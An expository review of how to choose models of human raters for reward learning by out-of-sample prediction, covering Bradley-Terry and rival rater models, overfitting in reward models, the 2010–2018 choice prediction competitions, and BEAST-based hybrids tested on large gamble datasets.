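# Choosing among models of human raters by out-of-sample prediction

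## Models of human raters and what it means to test them on unseen choices

A rater model predicts how a person will judge. Given two outputs of an AI system and an assumption about what the person values, it gives the probability that the person will call the first one better. Developers need such models because they train many AI systems on human judgments, and a judgment is only indirect evidence of what someone wants. People misread, get tired and disagree with one another. Psychologists have built models of this kind since the 1920s, and economists use them too, so there are many to choose from. One way to choose is out-of-sample prediction, which means fitting every model to one set of judgments and then checking which best predicts another set that was not used to build any of them.

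### Training on human feedback

Rater models matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, raters compare outputs, usually two at a time, and each recorded judgment is called a label. Developers then fit a reward function, which gives each output a numerical score, to the labels. Finally, they train the system, called the policy, to produce outputs that score highly.

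In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward function to raters' choices for simulated robots and Atari video games. The raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to say which was better. A policy needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice on these tasks, far more than anyone could watch, so it was trained on the fitted reward function, and the raters gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to score by formula.

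The method reached language models a few years later. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The model first learned to imitate answers the contractors had written. Raters then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which is a reward function learned from labels. They built it by removing a language model's final layer and training the model to output a single number for each answer. They then trained the policy to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, because a policy trained only to raise its score can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which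 had over a hundred times as many parameters.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of questions and answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Models still learn style and other hard-to-quantify qualities mainly from human preferences.

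A single label carries very little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The rater prefers the second answer. They may have chosen it because it was right, because it was longer or because it came with a caution, but the label records only the preference.

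### From rewards to choices

Fitting a reward function means searching for the scores under which the observed labels are most probable. This requires a rater model, which defines the probability that raters prefer one answer to another, given the scores. Suppose a candidate reward function gives answer A a score of 2.00 and answer B a score of 1.15. Raters who unfailingly choose whatever they value more would always pick A, but others might pick it barely more than half the time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the quantity that the fit minimises as "under-specified" until someone defines this probability.

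Nearly everyone in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two rewards. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In the example, the difference in reward is 0.85. Since e^−0.85 is about 0.43, the probability is 1/1.43, or 70%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The difference in reward equals the log-odds of the preference. Odds of 70 to 30 are about 2.33 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is about 0.85. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this preference model is the binary logit model economists use for consumer choice.

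The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so developers cannot infer the zero point from the labels and set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a single number captures everything about an answer that affects the choice. It also makes an assumption about raters' errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the standard derivation, in which each option has a true value to the rater, who perceives that value with some random error and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution gives the older Thurstone model instead.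 Judging from the literature, the Gumbel distribution seems to be popular in large part because it keeps the algebra simple. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a messier process, in which labels also depend on raters' fatigue, instructions and expertise, and on real disagreement about values.

Reward learning uses the formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call a model that predicts choices from goals a forward model, and one that infers goals from choices an inverse model. If 70 of 100 people prefer A to B, inverting the rater model gives A an estimated value 0.85 higher than B's. A different forward model would give a different estimate from the same 100 labels.

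Christiano and colleagues modified the plain Bradley-Terry model by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the better clip is. The predicted probability that a rater prefers either clip therefore can't exceed 95%. If 90 of 100 raters prefer clip A, the plain model puts the difference in reward at 2.20. The modified model puts it at 2.83, more than a quarter higher, because some of the ten raters who chose B presumably answered at random. Other rater models change more than the error rate, and some of them change what raters are assumed to be judging.

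### Rater model and reward model

People often confuse the rater model with the reward model, and the standard term "Bradley-Terry reward model" adds to the confusion. The rater model is the rule that turns rewards into probabilities of labels. It typically has no adjustable parameters, or one or two, such as the 10% above. The reward model supplies the rewards, and in InstructGPT it was a network with six billion parameters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats them as separate stages of work, first choosing a model of how people give feedback and then using it to recover the values behind the feedback.

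Predicting a label requires both a reward model and a rater model. Suppose together they predict that 70% of raters will prefer response A, and only 55% do. The reward model may have scored A too high, or the rewards may be about right and people may choose less consistently than the rater model assumes. The labels for that comparison cannot separate the two explanations. A reported score for how well a language-model reward model predicts new labels is therefore a score for both models together, and by itself it is weak evidence about the rater model.

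When the researcher knows the rewards, or has something close to them, bad predictions are mostly due to the rater model. In laboratory studies of risky choice, people pick between two gambles whose payoffs and probabilities they are shown. In the experiment by Knox and colleagues, people judged the movements of a delivery vehicle on a grid, and the researchers had set the rewards themselves: 50 points for reaching the destination, minus 50 for ending at a sheep, and minus 1 for an ordinary step on a white road. Nobody knows the rewards for chatbot answers in this way, so the best a researcher can do is keep the data and the network design fixed, change only the rater model, refit, and compare.

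Even then, the choice of score can hide the difference between rater models. Reward models are usually scored by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the answer with the higher reward is the one the rater preferred. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and that many rules other than Bradley-Terry can do this. But accuracy can't distinguish such rules when the rewards are held fixed, because every rater model in which a higher reward means a better chance of being chosen predicts the same favourite in each pair. The models differ in the probabilities they assign to the choices, so a test has to score those probabilities.

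### Fitting past choices and predicting new ones

A model can fit the data used to build it almost perfectly and still be useless on new data. *Description, prediction and causation*, a review of methods in developmental research, describes a demonstration in which a researcher generated 51 unrelated random variables for 100 imaginary people and used 50 of them to predict the last one. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of variation that the model accounts for. Its true value was zero, but the fitted value was 0.60. A model with only the four best predictors still had an R² of 0.18, with a very small p-value.

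This is overfitting. Any finite set of observations contains accidental patterns, and a model with enough adjustable parameters will fit them. Those patterns do not recur in the next set, so fitting them does not improve the model's predictions there and can make them worse.

The same thing happens in some real psychological data. *Putting Psychology to the Test* (Rocca and Yarkoni, 2021) reanalysed two well-known effects that had replicated at many sites with p-values below .001. In the first, people guess the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that is far too high or far too low. Which number they saw accounted for 57% of the variation in their guesses, both in the data used to fit the model and in new people. In the second, the sunk-cost effect, people say how likely they would be to go to a football game on a freezing day, having either paid for the ticket or received it free.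 Despite the small p-value, R² was only 0.02 on the fitted data and −0.02 on new people, which means that the model predicted new people's answers worse than giving everyone the average answer would.

Researchers can test a model on unseen choices by fitting it to one part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest, called the held-out set. When data are scarce, they can use cross-validation, which repeats this process with each part held out in turn. *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* describes cross-validation as a standard way to find which of several models generalises best.

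Reward models badly need this check because they have billions of parameters and are often trained on only tens of thousands of comparisons. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) deliberately trained reward models for three passes over the same labels. The loss on the training data dropped sharply after each pass, a sign that the networks were memorising individual comparisons. Accuracy on held-out labels peaked after the first pass, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on a second dataset, Community. The report on Cohere's language model *Command A* (2025) describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on the second pass. According to Lambert, training for one pass is now the most common practice.

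A model can also see the same answer repeatedly within a single pass through the data. When a rater ranks nine answers, the ranking yields 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting and considerably improved predictions on held-out labels.

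A held-out set also becomes less reliable as a test once it is used to adjust or choose a model. Christiano and colleagues set aside a fraction 1/e of their labels, about 37%, and adjusted the training until the loss on those labels was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. This is a sensible way to control overfitting, but the held-out labels helped shape the model, so its score on them is no longer a clean test. A similar problem arises when a team tries twenty rater models on one held-out set and reports the best score, because the winning model will usually have been a little lucky. A fair estimate requires further labels that played no part in training or choosing the model.

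It also matters whether the new labels come from new raters. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained on the labels from four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the unfamiliar raters, against 72.4% for raters whose other labels were in the training data. The drop is modest and was measured on a single firm's contractors, but a test that mixed all the raters' labels together would not have revealed it.

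Ho and Griffiths attribute machine learning's mixed record in predicting human choices to differences in the amount of data. With few examples, a model that builds in a good theory of behaviour tends to predict better because it is less free to fit noise. With many examples, the theory's errors become the main limit on its accuracy, and a flexible model can predict better. A ranking of rater models therefore holds for roughly the amount of data used to produce it.

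### Two questions about a rater model

Someone choosing a rater model wants to know which candidate best predicts the labels that people will give, and whether that candidate also leads to the policy that people would want. Answering the first question does not answer the second, because training uses the rewards inferred in the course of predicting the labels rather than the predicted labels themselves. Training also pushes the policy towards outputs that may look quite unlike anything the raters compared.

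*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), which studies learning from demonstrations rather than comparisons, proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the human can produce a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the error in the reward kept shrinking as the human model came closer to real behaviour, which is a fair reason to want good predictors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

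## How choice prediction competitions are run and what they found

Behavioural scientists sometimes hold an open competition to find out which model best predicts people's choices. The organisers publish the results of one experiment, invite anyone to submit a model, and score the models on a second experiment whose results no entrant has seen. Participants in these experiments choose between gambles for small sums of money, so the researchers know what each option is worth.

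### The 2010 design

Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and the economist Alvin Roth organised the contest that the later ones follow. In *A Choice Prediction Competition*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2010) write that one problem they hoped to fix was that published theories of choice often made no definite predictions. For example, a paper might show that people give too much weight to rare events without saying when, although in some settings people give them too little. The organisers call this the "1-800 critique", which says that authors should print a toll-free number with each model so that readers can ring and ask what it predicts.

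They also worried about researchers testing their own models. Someone who compares several models has often written one of them, and is more likely to finish the paper if that one wins. Readers know this and discount the result. A fair comparison is also expensive because it takes a large experiment on many problems, and few researchers want to pay for one that may show a rival was right. In a competition, the organisers pay for that experiment once for everybody.

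In every problem, one option paid a medium amount for certain, and the other paid a high amount with some probability and a low amount otherwise. In one, people chose between 7.7 shekels for sure and a gamble that paid 8 shekels with a probability of 92% and 0.8 shekels otherwise. A computer drew the amounts and probabilities at random, so researchers couldn't pick problems that suited a favourite theory. The high payoff was rare in about a third of the problems, and the low payoff was rare in another third. On average, the sure amount equalled the gamble's expected value (its average payoff over many plays).

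In March 2008, 160 students at the Technion in Israel made choices in 60 of these problems, the estimation set. The organisers posted the results online at the start of April, with several baseline models. In May, another 160 students from the same university faced 60 new problems, the competition set, generated by the same random procedure. The organisers did not look at the new results until 2 September, the day after submissions closed.

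Each entry was a computer program, with all its parameters already fixed, that read the payoffs and probabilities of a problem and predicted the share of people who would take the gamble. This addressed the 1-800 critique, since anyone could run the program without asking its author anything. The organisers announced in advance that the winner would be the program with the smallest average squared difference between the predicted and observed shares. They converted this error into an equivalent number of observations (ENO), the number of people one would have to observe to predict as well as the model does.

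The baselines gave entrants working examples to copy. In each competition, the organisers posted the best model they could find as the strongest baseline, partly to deter entries that had no chance. The main prize was co-authorship of the paper.

### What the 2010 competitions found

The three competitions differed in how participants learned about the options. In the description condition, they read the payoffs and probabilities and chose once. In the sampling condition, they saw two decks of cards, drew from each as often as they liked, and then chose once for money. In the repeated condition, they pressed one of two unmarked buttons 100 times and saw what each press paid. Fourteen teams submitted 23 models.

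| Condition | Organisers' best baseline (ENO) | Winning entry (ENO) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Stochastic prospect theory (81) | Logistic regression (56) |
| Sampling | Small mental samples of varying size (15) | Average of four choice rules (26) |
| Repeated | Sampling from memory, always including the latest outcome (47) | A general model of human memory (33) |

The winning entry beat the best baseline only in the sampling condition. Erev and colleagues admit that a pessimist could conclude that competitions are a poor way to produce good models. They prefer the explanation that the baselines were small modifications of models that had already predicted well in earlier research, while the entrants tried more creative ideas. Under either explanation, the baselines matter to someone choosing a model, because without them the winning regression would have wrongly looked like the best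 available model of described gambles.

The baseline that beat it is a version of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. In prospect theory, people convert payoffs into subjective values, with losses counting for more than gains of the same size. They also convert probabilities into decision weights, which exaggerate small probabilities, and pick the option with the higher weighted value, V. The usual form of the theory is deterministic, so it predicts that everybody makes the same choice in a given problem. If 75% of people take the gamble in one problem and 100% in another, it can do no better than predict 100% for both. This form of prospect theory had an ENO of only about 2.

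The stochastic version adds a rule for inconsistency:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(μ/D)(V(gamble) − V(sure amount)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by μ/D. The constant μ sets how sensitive people are to differences in value, and the organisers' best fit was 2.15. D measures how far apart the two options' payoffs are, so the same difference in value has less effect when they are further apart.

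In the 7.7-shekel problem, the fitted model gives the 92% chance a weight of about 0.81. The 8% chance of a poor payoff gets the remaining 0.19, more than double its probability. The weighted value of the gamble is about 5.3, compared with 6.2 for the sure amount, so the deterministic theory predicts that nobody gambles. The stochastic version predicts that about one person in five does, and in the experiment 20% did.

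The winning entry in this condition, by Ernan Haruvy, was a logistic regression on the payoffs, the probability and the expected value. It fitted the estimation set better than stochastic prospect theory, with an error of 0.0099 against 0.0116, but predicted the competition set worse, with an error of 0.0126 against 0.0102. A third model, which combined prospect theory with aspiration levels, had the best fit of the three, at 0.0088, and the worst prediction, at 0.0165. Ranking the three models by fit therefore gives the reverse of their ranking by prediction. (The published ENO of 56 for Haruvy's model looks too high, because the formula that reproduces the other entries' ENOs gives about 37.)

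The organisers also tested intuition by asking 32 Harvard students to predict the shares in the description condition. The students first played every problem themselves for real money, and the organisers paid them according to the accuracy of their predictions. The median student had an ENO of 1.88, while answering 50% every time would have scored 1.89. The students' average guess was closer to 50% than the true share in 97% of the problems. In one problem, where the gamble could only lose more than the sure option did, 10% of participants took the gamble, but the students' average guess was 34%. The study was small and covered one kind of choice, but it gives developers a reason to be wary of picking a rater model because it matches their own sense of how raters behave.

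Stefan Herzog, Robin Hau and Ralph Hertwig won the sampling condition by averaging four rules with equal weight. Under two of the rules, people compare average payoffs in small samples. The third was a form of prospect theory, and under the fourth, people compare the options one feature at a time. Averaging works when the models make different errors, because some of the errors cancel out. It may also have worked here because different people use different rules, but the result does not separate the two explanations.

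Terrence Stewart, Robert West and Christian Lebiere won the repeated condition. They used ACT-R, a general theory of human memory, with settings close to the defaults. Their model simulates a person who recalls the outcomes of earlier choices in a similar context and picks the option whose recalled outcomes have the better average. Recent and frequent outcomes are easier to recall. The organisers' baseline relied on a similar idea.

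People treated rare events differently in the three conditions. In one competition problem, they could accept a sure loss of 24.2 shekels or take a gamble with a 6% chance of losing 9.7 and a 94% chance of losing 24.8. When told the odds, 95% gambled. Half did so after sampling, and in the repeated condition people gambled on 30% of trials. Models that predicted well when people read the odds did badly when people learned from experience, and vice versa.

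### Fourteen anomalies in one competition

This left no obvious model for situations that mix description with experience. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues) gives the example of a device that records how someone drives and rewards safe driving. Drivers are told the incentives and then experience them. The 2015 competition was for a single model that could handle such cases.

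The organisers started from 14 known anomalies, which are patterns of choice that depart from maximising expected payoff. They include the Allais paradox, in which people accept a lower expected payoff for certainty, and the Ellsberg paradox, in which they avoid unknown odds. The organisers then defined a single space of problems that covered all 14. Participants faced each problem 25 times in a row. They got no feedback in the first five rounds, and after that they saw what both options had paid.

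All 14 anomalies appeared, but most were weaker than in the original studies. In the classic demonstration of the reflection effect, 20% of people preferred an 80% chance of winning 4,000 to a sure 3,000, and 92% preferred the gamble when the same amounts were losses. With payoffs of 4 and 3 shekels, 42% chose the gamble for gains and 49% for losses. After feedback the effect reversed, with 65% gambling for gains and 40% for losses. The small payoffs may partly explain the weaker effects, but a model built to match the original results would have predicted these participants' choices badly.

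Erev and colleagues judged models by their predictions for unseen problems, to guard against overfitting. Entrants could study 30 problems that displayed the anomalies and 60 drawn at random from the same space. The organisers called for entries in January 2015, ran the test experiment in April, and published its results only after the May deadline.

The organisers received 25 models. Three were variants of prospect theory, 14 resembled the organisers' baseline, BEAST, and seven relied mainly on statistical methods such as machine learning. Variants of BEAST took all of the top 12 places. Even though they made up more than half the field, this would almost never happen by luck. According to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), the winner was a small extension of BEAST with no machine learning, and BEAST itself beat every machine-learning method that did not use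 behavioural theory.

### How BEAST works

BEAST stands for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. It predicts a choice rate by simulating a crowd of people who differ from one another and counting how many choose each option. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes a version with 4,000 simulated people. Each of them chooses option A over option B if

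[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of an option's expected value. It equals the expected value, with no subjective weighting, when the problem states the odds, and is a guess when the odds are hidden. ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines. The last term, e, is random noise from a normal distribution, and it is smaller when one option is plainly better than the other.

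In the published calibration, which *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) reproduces, each person draws an imagined sample of only one to three outcomes. A person may draw them in four ways, which the model's developers call sampling tools, and each tool helps to explain a different group of anomalies.

The unbiased tool draws outcomes at their true odds. Take a choice between 1 shekel for sure and a 5% chance of 20 shekels, which have the same expected value. Three draws from the gamble miss the 20 about 86% of the time, and the gamble then looks worthless. Only 29% of participants took it once they had feedback. When both options were losses, the same tool made the gamble look harmless, and 64% took it. In general, the unbiased tool favours the option that pays more most of the time, which people are also less likely to regret straight away.

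With the equal-weighting tool, people imagine all possible outcomes as equally likely. Suppose the options are 2 shekels for sure, or a 1% chance of 101 shekels and otherwise 1 shekel. The expected values are again equal, but under equal weighting the gamble looks worth 51 shekels. Before feedback, 55% of people chose the gamble. This tool gives rare events the excessive weight that prospect theory captures with its decision weights.

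A third tool, the sign tool, uses only whether each payoff is a gain, a loss or nothing. Without feedback, 35% of people chose an even chance of 2 shekels or nothing over a sure shekel. When the organisers added a shekel to every payoff, 41% chose the gamble. The sign tool fits this small difference because it favours the sure payoff in the first problem but neither option in the second, where every payoff is a gain.

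The last tool, contingent pessimism, is biased towards the worst possible outcome. People tend to prefer a sure 3 shekels to an 80% chance of 4, since the gamble can pay nothing. When both probabilities are cut to a quarter, to 25% and 20%, either option can pay nothing, so pessimism no longer favours the smaller prize. The share choosing the 4-shekel option rose from 42% to 61%, a reversal known as the Allais paradox.

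With feedback, people become more sensitive to the chance of immediate regret, which the unbiased tool captures. BEAST can therefore reproduce the shift from overweighting rare events to underweighting them as people gain experience, without switching to another model. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, interpret the sampling psychologically. They propose that people don't fully trust a description of the odds, but use it as a cue to recall similar situations and then do what worked best in those.

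The problems above show the difference from a Bradley-Terry model. Before feedback, 55% of people gambled in the 101-shekel problem, 35% when the gamble was an even chance of 2 shekels or nothing, and 41% when every payoff was a shekel higher. The two options had equal expected values in all three problems, so a Bradley-Terry model that uses expected payoff as the reward would predict 50% each time. To match the data, it would need rewards other than the payoffs participants faced.

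### The 2018 competition

After 2015, the next question was whether machine learning that drew on the theory could improve on BEAST. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) describe a second contest, CPC18, that encouraged such entries, in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. The organisers widened the space of problems by allowing both options to have up to ten outcomes. They released data on 210 problems for training and later tested the models on 60 new ones. Each model had to predict the choice rate for every test problem in five successive blocks of five rounds, a total of 300 predictions.

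The rules of this contest were stricter than in 2010. Each researcher could be named on at most two regular submissions, which limited how much anyone could benefit from luck by entering many times. Entrants submitted their code by 24 July 2018, and the organisers published the test problems the next day. Entrants then ran their programs and sent in their predictions before the organisers released the results. The organisers also reran the code of the top ten entries to check that it produced the reported predictions.

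Forty-six teams registered, and the competition received 20 submissions. Seven combined behavioural theory with machine learning, and only one used no behavioural theory.

The winner was BEAST-GB, a hybrid by David Bourgin, Joshua Peterson and three colleagues. It uses gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by those before it. The trees' inputs are the problem's payoffs and probabilities, simple comparisons such as the difference in expected value, BEAST's own prediction, and features based on the ideas behind BEAST, such as the probability that option A will pay more than option B.

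BEAST-GB won with a mean squared error of 0.00569. A purely behavioural model came second, at 0.00589. It changed how much BEAST relies on expected value and how much on the mental sample. To see how far the ranking depended on the choice of test problems, Plonsky and colleagues drew 10,000 new sets of 60 from the original 60, with repeats allowed. The runner-up beat the winner in about 40% of them. By this test, 11 other entries were not significantly worse than BEAST-GB. An early version of the report used a slightly different test and counted 14. It also gave ENOs of 23.7 for the winner, 22.7 for the runner-up and 15.2 for the one theory-free entry, which came 16th.

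The result supports the theory in BEAST much more strongly than it supports gradient boosting. All 12 leading entries used BEAST or features derived from it. The winner's error was about 20% lower than that of the organisers' behavioural baseline, but a model without machine learning did nearly as well.

Plonsky and colleagues also removed groups of features from BEAST-GB, retrained it and tested it again. Removing BEAST's prediction more than doubled the error and lowered completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over random guessing that a model delivers, from 92.6% to 82.8%. Removing the other features based on BEAST's ideas raised the error by 18%, even though the model still had BEAST's prediction. Removing the simple comparisons made very little difference.

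The researchers then tried other theories in place of BEAST, using only the problems with stated odds and no feedback. Prospect theory was designed for problems like these, and BEAST's parameters had not been fitted specifically to them. The hybrid was 90% complete when it used BEAST's prediction and 67% complete when it used that of the next best theory, a version of prospect theory. The researchers, some of whom had helped to develop BEAST, ran these comparisons after the contest, so the comparisons lack the protection that the contest provides. But the gap is large and agrees with the ranking of the entries.

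CPC18 also had a second track, on predicting individuals. The organisers picked 30 participants, released each one's choices on 25 problems, and asked entrants to predict the same person's choices on five others. They also provided data on how other people had chosen in those five. None of the 12 submissions beat the naive baseline, which predicted that each person would behave like the average person, and the winning entry was a variation on that baseline. This is discouraging for modelling raters individually, because the 25 problems were each repeated 25 times, and most raters supply less data than that on comparable items.

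### One score or several

All three contests ranked models by squared error alone. The organisers acknowledge some of the drawbacks. In their 2010 report, Erev and colleagues say that the emphasis on accuracy "came at the expense of other desirable modeling properties such as simplicity". Their example is the winner of the sampling condition, which contains four models and many parameters.

Scoring only accuracy on average choice rates also affects which models people enter. The sensible strategy is to adjust the published baseline. Entrants have no reason to submit a simpler model that predicts almost as well, or one that explains why people differ, so the competition is unlikely to show the merits of such models. The entries do seem to have become more alike. In 2010 they ranged from logistic regression to neural networks and models of memory, whereas in 2015 more than half resembled the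 baseline, BEAST. This may only be because BEAST was a much better starting point than anything available before.

The natural remedy is to judge models on several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and ease of understanding. In 2026, Erev and colleagues proposed additional contests that reward explanation. Each team would describe its model on one page, from which independent judges would try to work out what the model predicts for new problems. A model would score well if the judges could anticipate its predictions and those predictions were right. A large set of decision trees would probably fail the first requirement, however accurate it was.

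If one model is more accurate and another is simpler, the winner depends on how much weight each criterion gets, and people may disagree about the weights. The organisers argue for one fixed score mainly on the grounds that it leaves no room for this judgment. Entrants may assume whatever they like about how people choose, because nobody assesses the assumptions. Erev and colleagues contrast this with peer review, where they think reviewers favour papers that share the reviewers' own assumptions. Because prospect theory had dominated research on risky choice for decades, they doubt that reviewers would have encouraged the assumptions behind BEAST.

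They illustrate the point with a simulated game in which researchers choose between a safe approach, worth 1 or 7 points, and a risky one, worth 0 or 20. The risky approach is better on average. If researchers can earn the higher payoff only by choosing the same approach as their reviewers, groups do worse than individuals working alone and often settle on the safe approach. If researchers earn points only when nobody outperforms them, they quickly move to the risky one. Because the payoffs are invented, the game shows how conformity could hold back a field but doesn't measure how often this happens.

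Explanation matters more for rater models because developers train the policy on the rewards a model infers, not on the choices it predicts.

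## Behavioural theory, machine learning and combinations of the two on large data sets

Entrants to CPC18, the 2018 competition, had only 210 problems to learn from, and those who built on a good theory had a large advantage. Researchers have since collected choices on thousands of problems, enough to test whether that advantage holds with more data. Someone building a rater model must likewise decide how much of the model to fix in advance and how much to learn from the labels.

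### Neural networks that start from a theory

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* introduced choices13k, a collection of 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles. The researchers drew the pairs at random from the space of problems used in the 2015 competition and recruited about 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each pair.

They also built a theory into a neural network. They generated about 100,000 new problems and used BEAST, the theory behind the leading competition entries, to predict how people would choose in each one. Then they trained a network to reproduce those predictions. Finally, they trained it further on real human choices, in very small steps so that it kept most of what it had learned from BEAST.

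On the 2015 competition problems, a network trained only on human choices had a mean squared error of 0.074, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST. The network that started from BEAST reached 0.0053, below the winning entry's 0.0088. But the test results were public by then, and the researchers collected choices13k partly because of the risk that models would be tuned to those results.

They held out 20% of the new problems and varied how much of the rest they used for training. With 1% of the training data (about 104 problems and 1,900 judgments), starting the network from BEAST instead of random settings more than halved its error, from 0.039 to 0.016. With a quarter of the training data, the difference was 0.0009. With all of it, the errors were almost the same, at 0.00945 with BEAST and 0.00947 without, although the network that started from BEAST still trained faster.

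### Relaxing the theory one assumption at a time

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used 9,831 problems from the same project to find out which assumptions of the classical theories make their predictions less accurate. They began with expected utility theory, in which people multiply the subjective value of each payoff by its probability and add up the results. Economists usually pick a formula for subjective value, but Peterson and colleagues used a neural network to find the best curve, and then removed further assumptions.

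| What the model can learn from the data | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| How people value payoffs (expected utility theory) | 81.41% |
| How people value payoffs and weigh probabilities (prospect theory) | 82.33% |
| Any rule that uses both gambles together | 84.81% |
| When to apply which of several classical theories | 84.15% |

The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other gamble offered. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow this, because it gives each answer a score that stays the same whatever the answer is compared with. The gambling data don't show that this assumption reduces accuracy as much for chatbot answers. A team can check by training a second network that reads both answers at once and comparing its predictions with the Bradley-Terry model's on held-out labels.

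The unrestricted network in the third row needs a lot of data and is hard to interpret. Peterson and colleagues therefore looked for the problems on which its predictions differed most from those of simpler theories, and used them to design the "mixture of theories" in the last row. This model has two curves for the value of payoffs and two for the weight of probabilities. Small networks take both gambles as input and determine how to blend the curves. One value curve weights losses more than gains, and the other weights them equally. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse one. The model predicted choices on new problems as well as the unrestricted network did, and needed less data.

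The ranking of the older theories also depended on the amount of data. Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, did better than the original when the researchers used about as much data as earlier experiments had, but worse when they used more. BEAST did better than every other model with small amounts of data but fell behind the best network with large amounts.

### BEAST-GB outside the competition

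The final report on CPC18 suggests that theory is still useful to a team with enough data, contrary to what the results above might imply. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) found that BEAST-GB, the hybrid of BEAST and decision trees that won the competition, predicts more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data.

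Plonsky and colleagues reported in a 2024 preprint that BEAST with its original parameters had a completeness of 65.8% on choices13k, meaning it captured about two thirds of the achievable improvement. Refitting BEAST to the new data raised this to 88.3%, about the same as Peterson's unrestricted network. BEAST-GB exceeded 92%.

They then removed parts of BEAST-GB and retrained it on the full training set. Removing BEAST's own prediction hardly changed the error. Removing the features based on BEAST's ideas raised it to 0.00877, and removing both raised it to 0.00915. With this much data, then, the algorithm could learn how to combine BEAST's ideas, but it couldn't fully learn the ideas themselves from the data.

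Theory still helped here, although its benefit had vanished in the earlier experiment with neural networks. One likely reason is that the earlier networks got only their starting point from BEAST, and further training can overwrite that, whereas BEAST-GB has the theory's features available throughout. Decision trees may also be less able than neural networks to construct such features from raw payoffs and probabilities.

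The second large data set was a much harder test for BEAST. It combines 15 experiments in which people chose once between simple gambles, without feedback. BEAST with its original parameters was only 36% complete, while the best version of prospect theory reached 93.8%. BEAST-GB, which uses BEAST's predictions among its inputs, reached 94.8%. BEAST's predictions were still useful because they put the problems in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between predicted and observed choice rates. BEAST gives expected value a large fixed weight, but people in many of these experiments gave it little attention. A learning algorithm can correct a consistent bias like this. BEAST-GB improved on prospect theory by only one percentage point, so a team that wanted a simple model would lose little accuracy by choosing prospect theory here.

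Plonsky and colleagues also trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the experiments and tested it on the fifteenth, which had new participants. Its completeness averaged 85%. Some problems had appeared in several experiments, so they could compare the model with a direct forecast, the choice rate observed for the same problem in other experiments. BEAST-GB's error was 10% lower than that of the direct forecast, and none of the behavioural models they tested beat the direct forecast. A team that moves from one pool of raters to another may also do better with a model fitted to many comparisons than by reusing the old pool's judgement on each one.

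### When people's consistency depends on the problem

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, studied games in which, unlike in gambles, two players each pick one of two options and their payoffs depend on both picks. They generated 2,416 games and recruited 4,900 people online to play 20 each without feedback, collecting 93,460 decisions.

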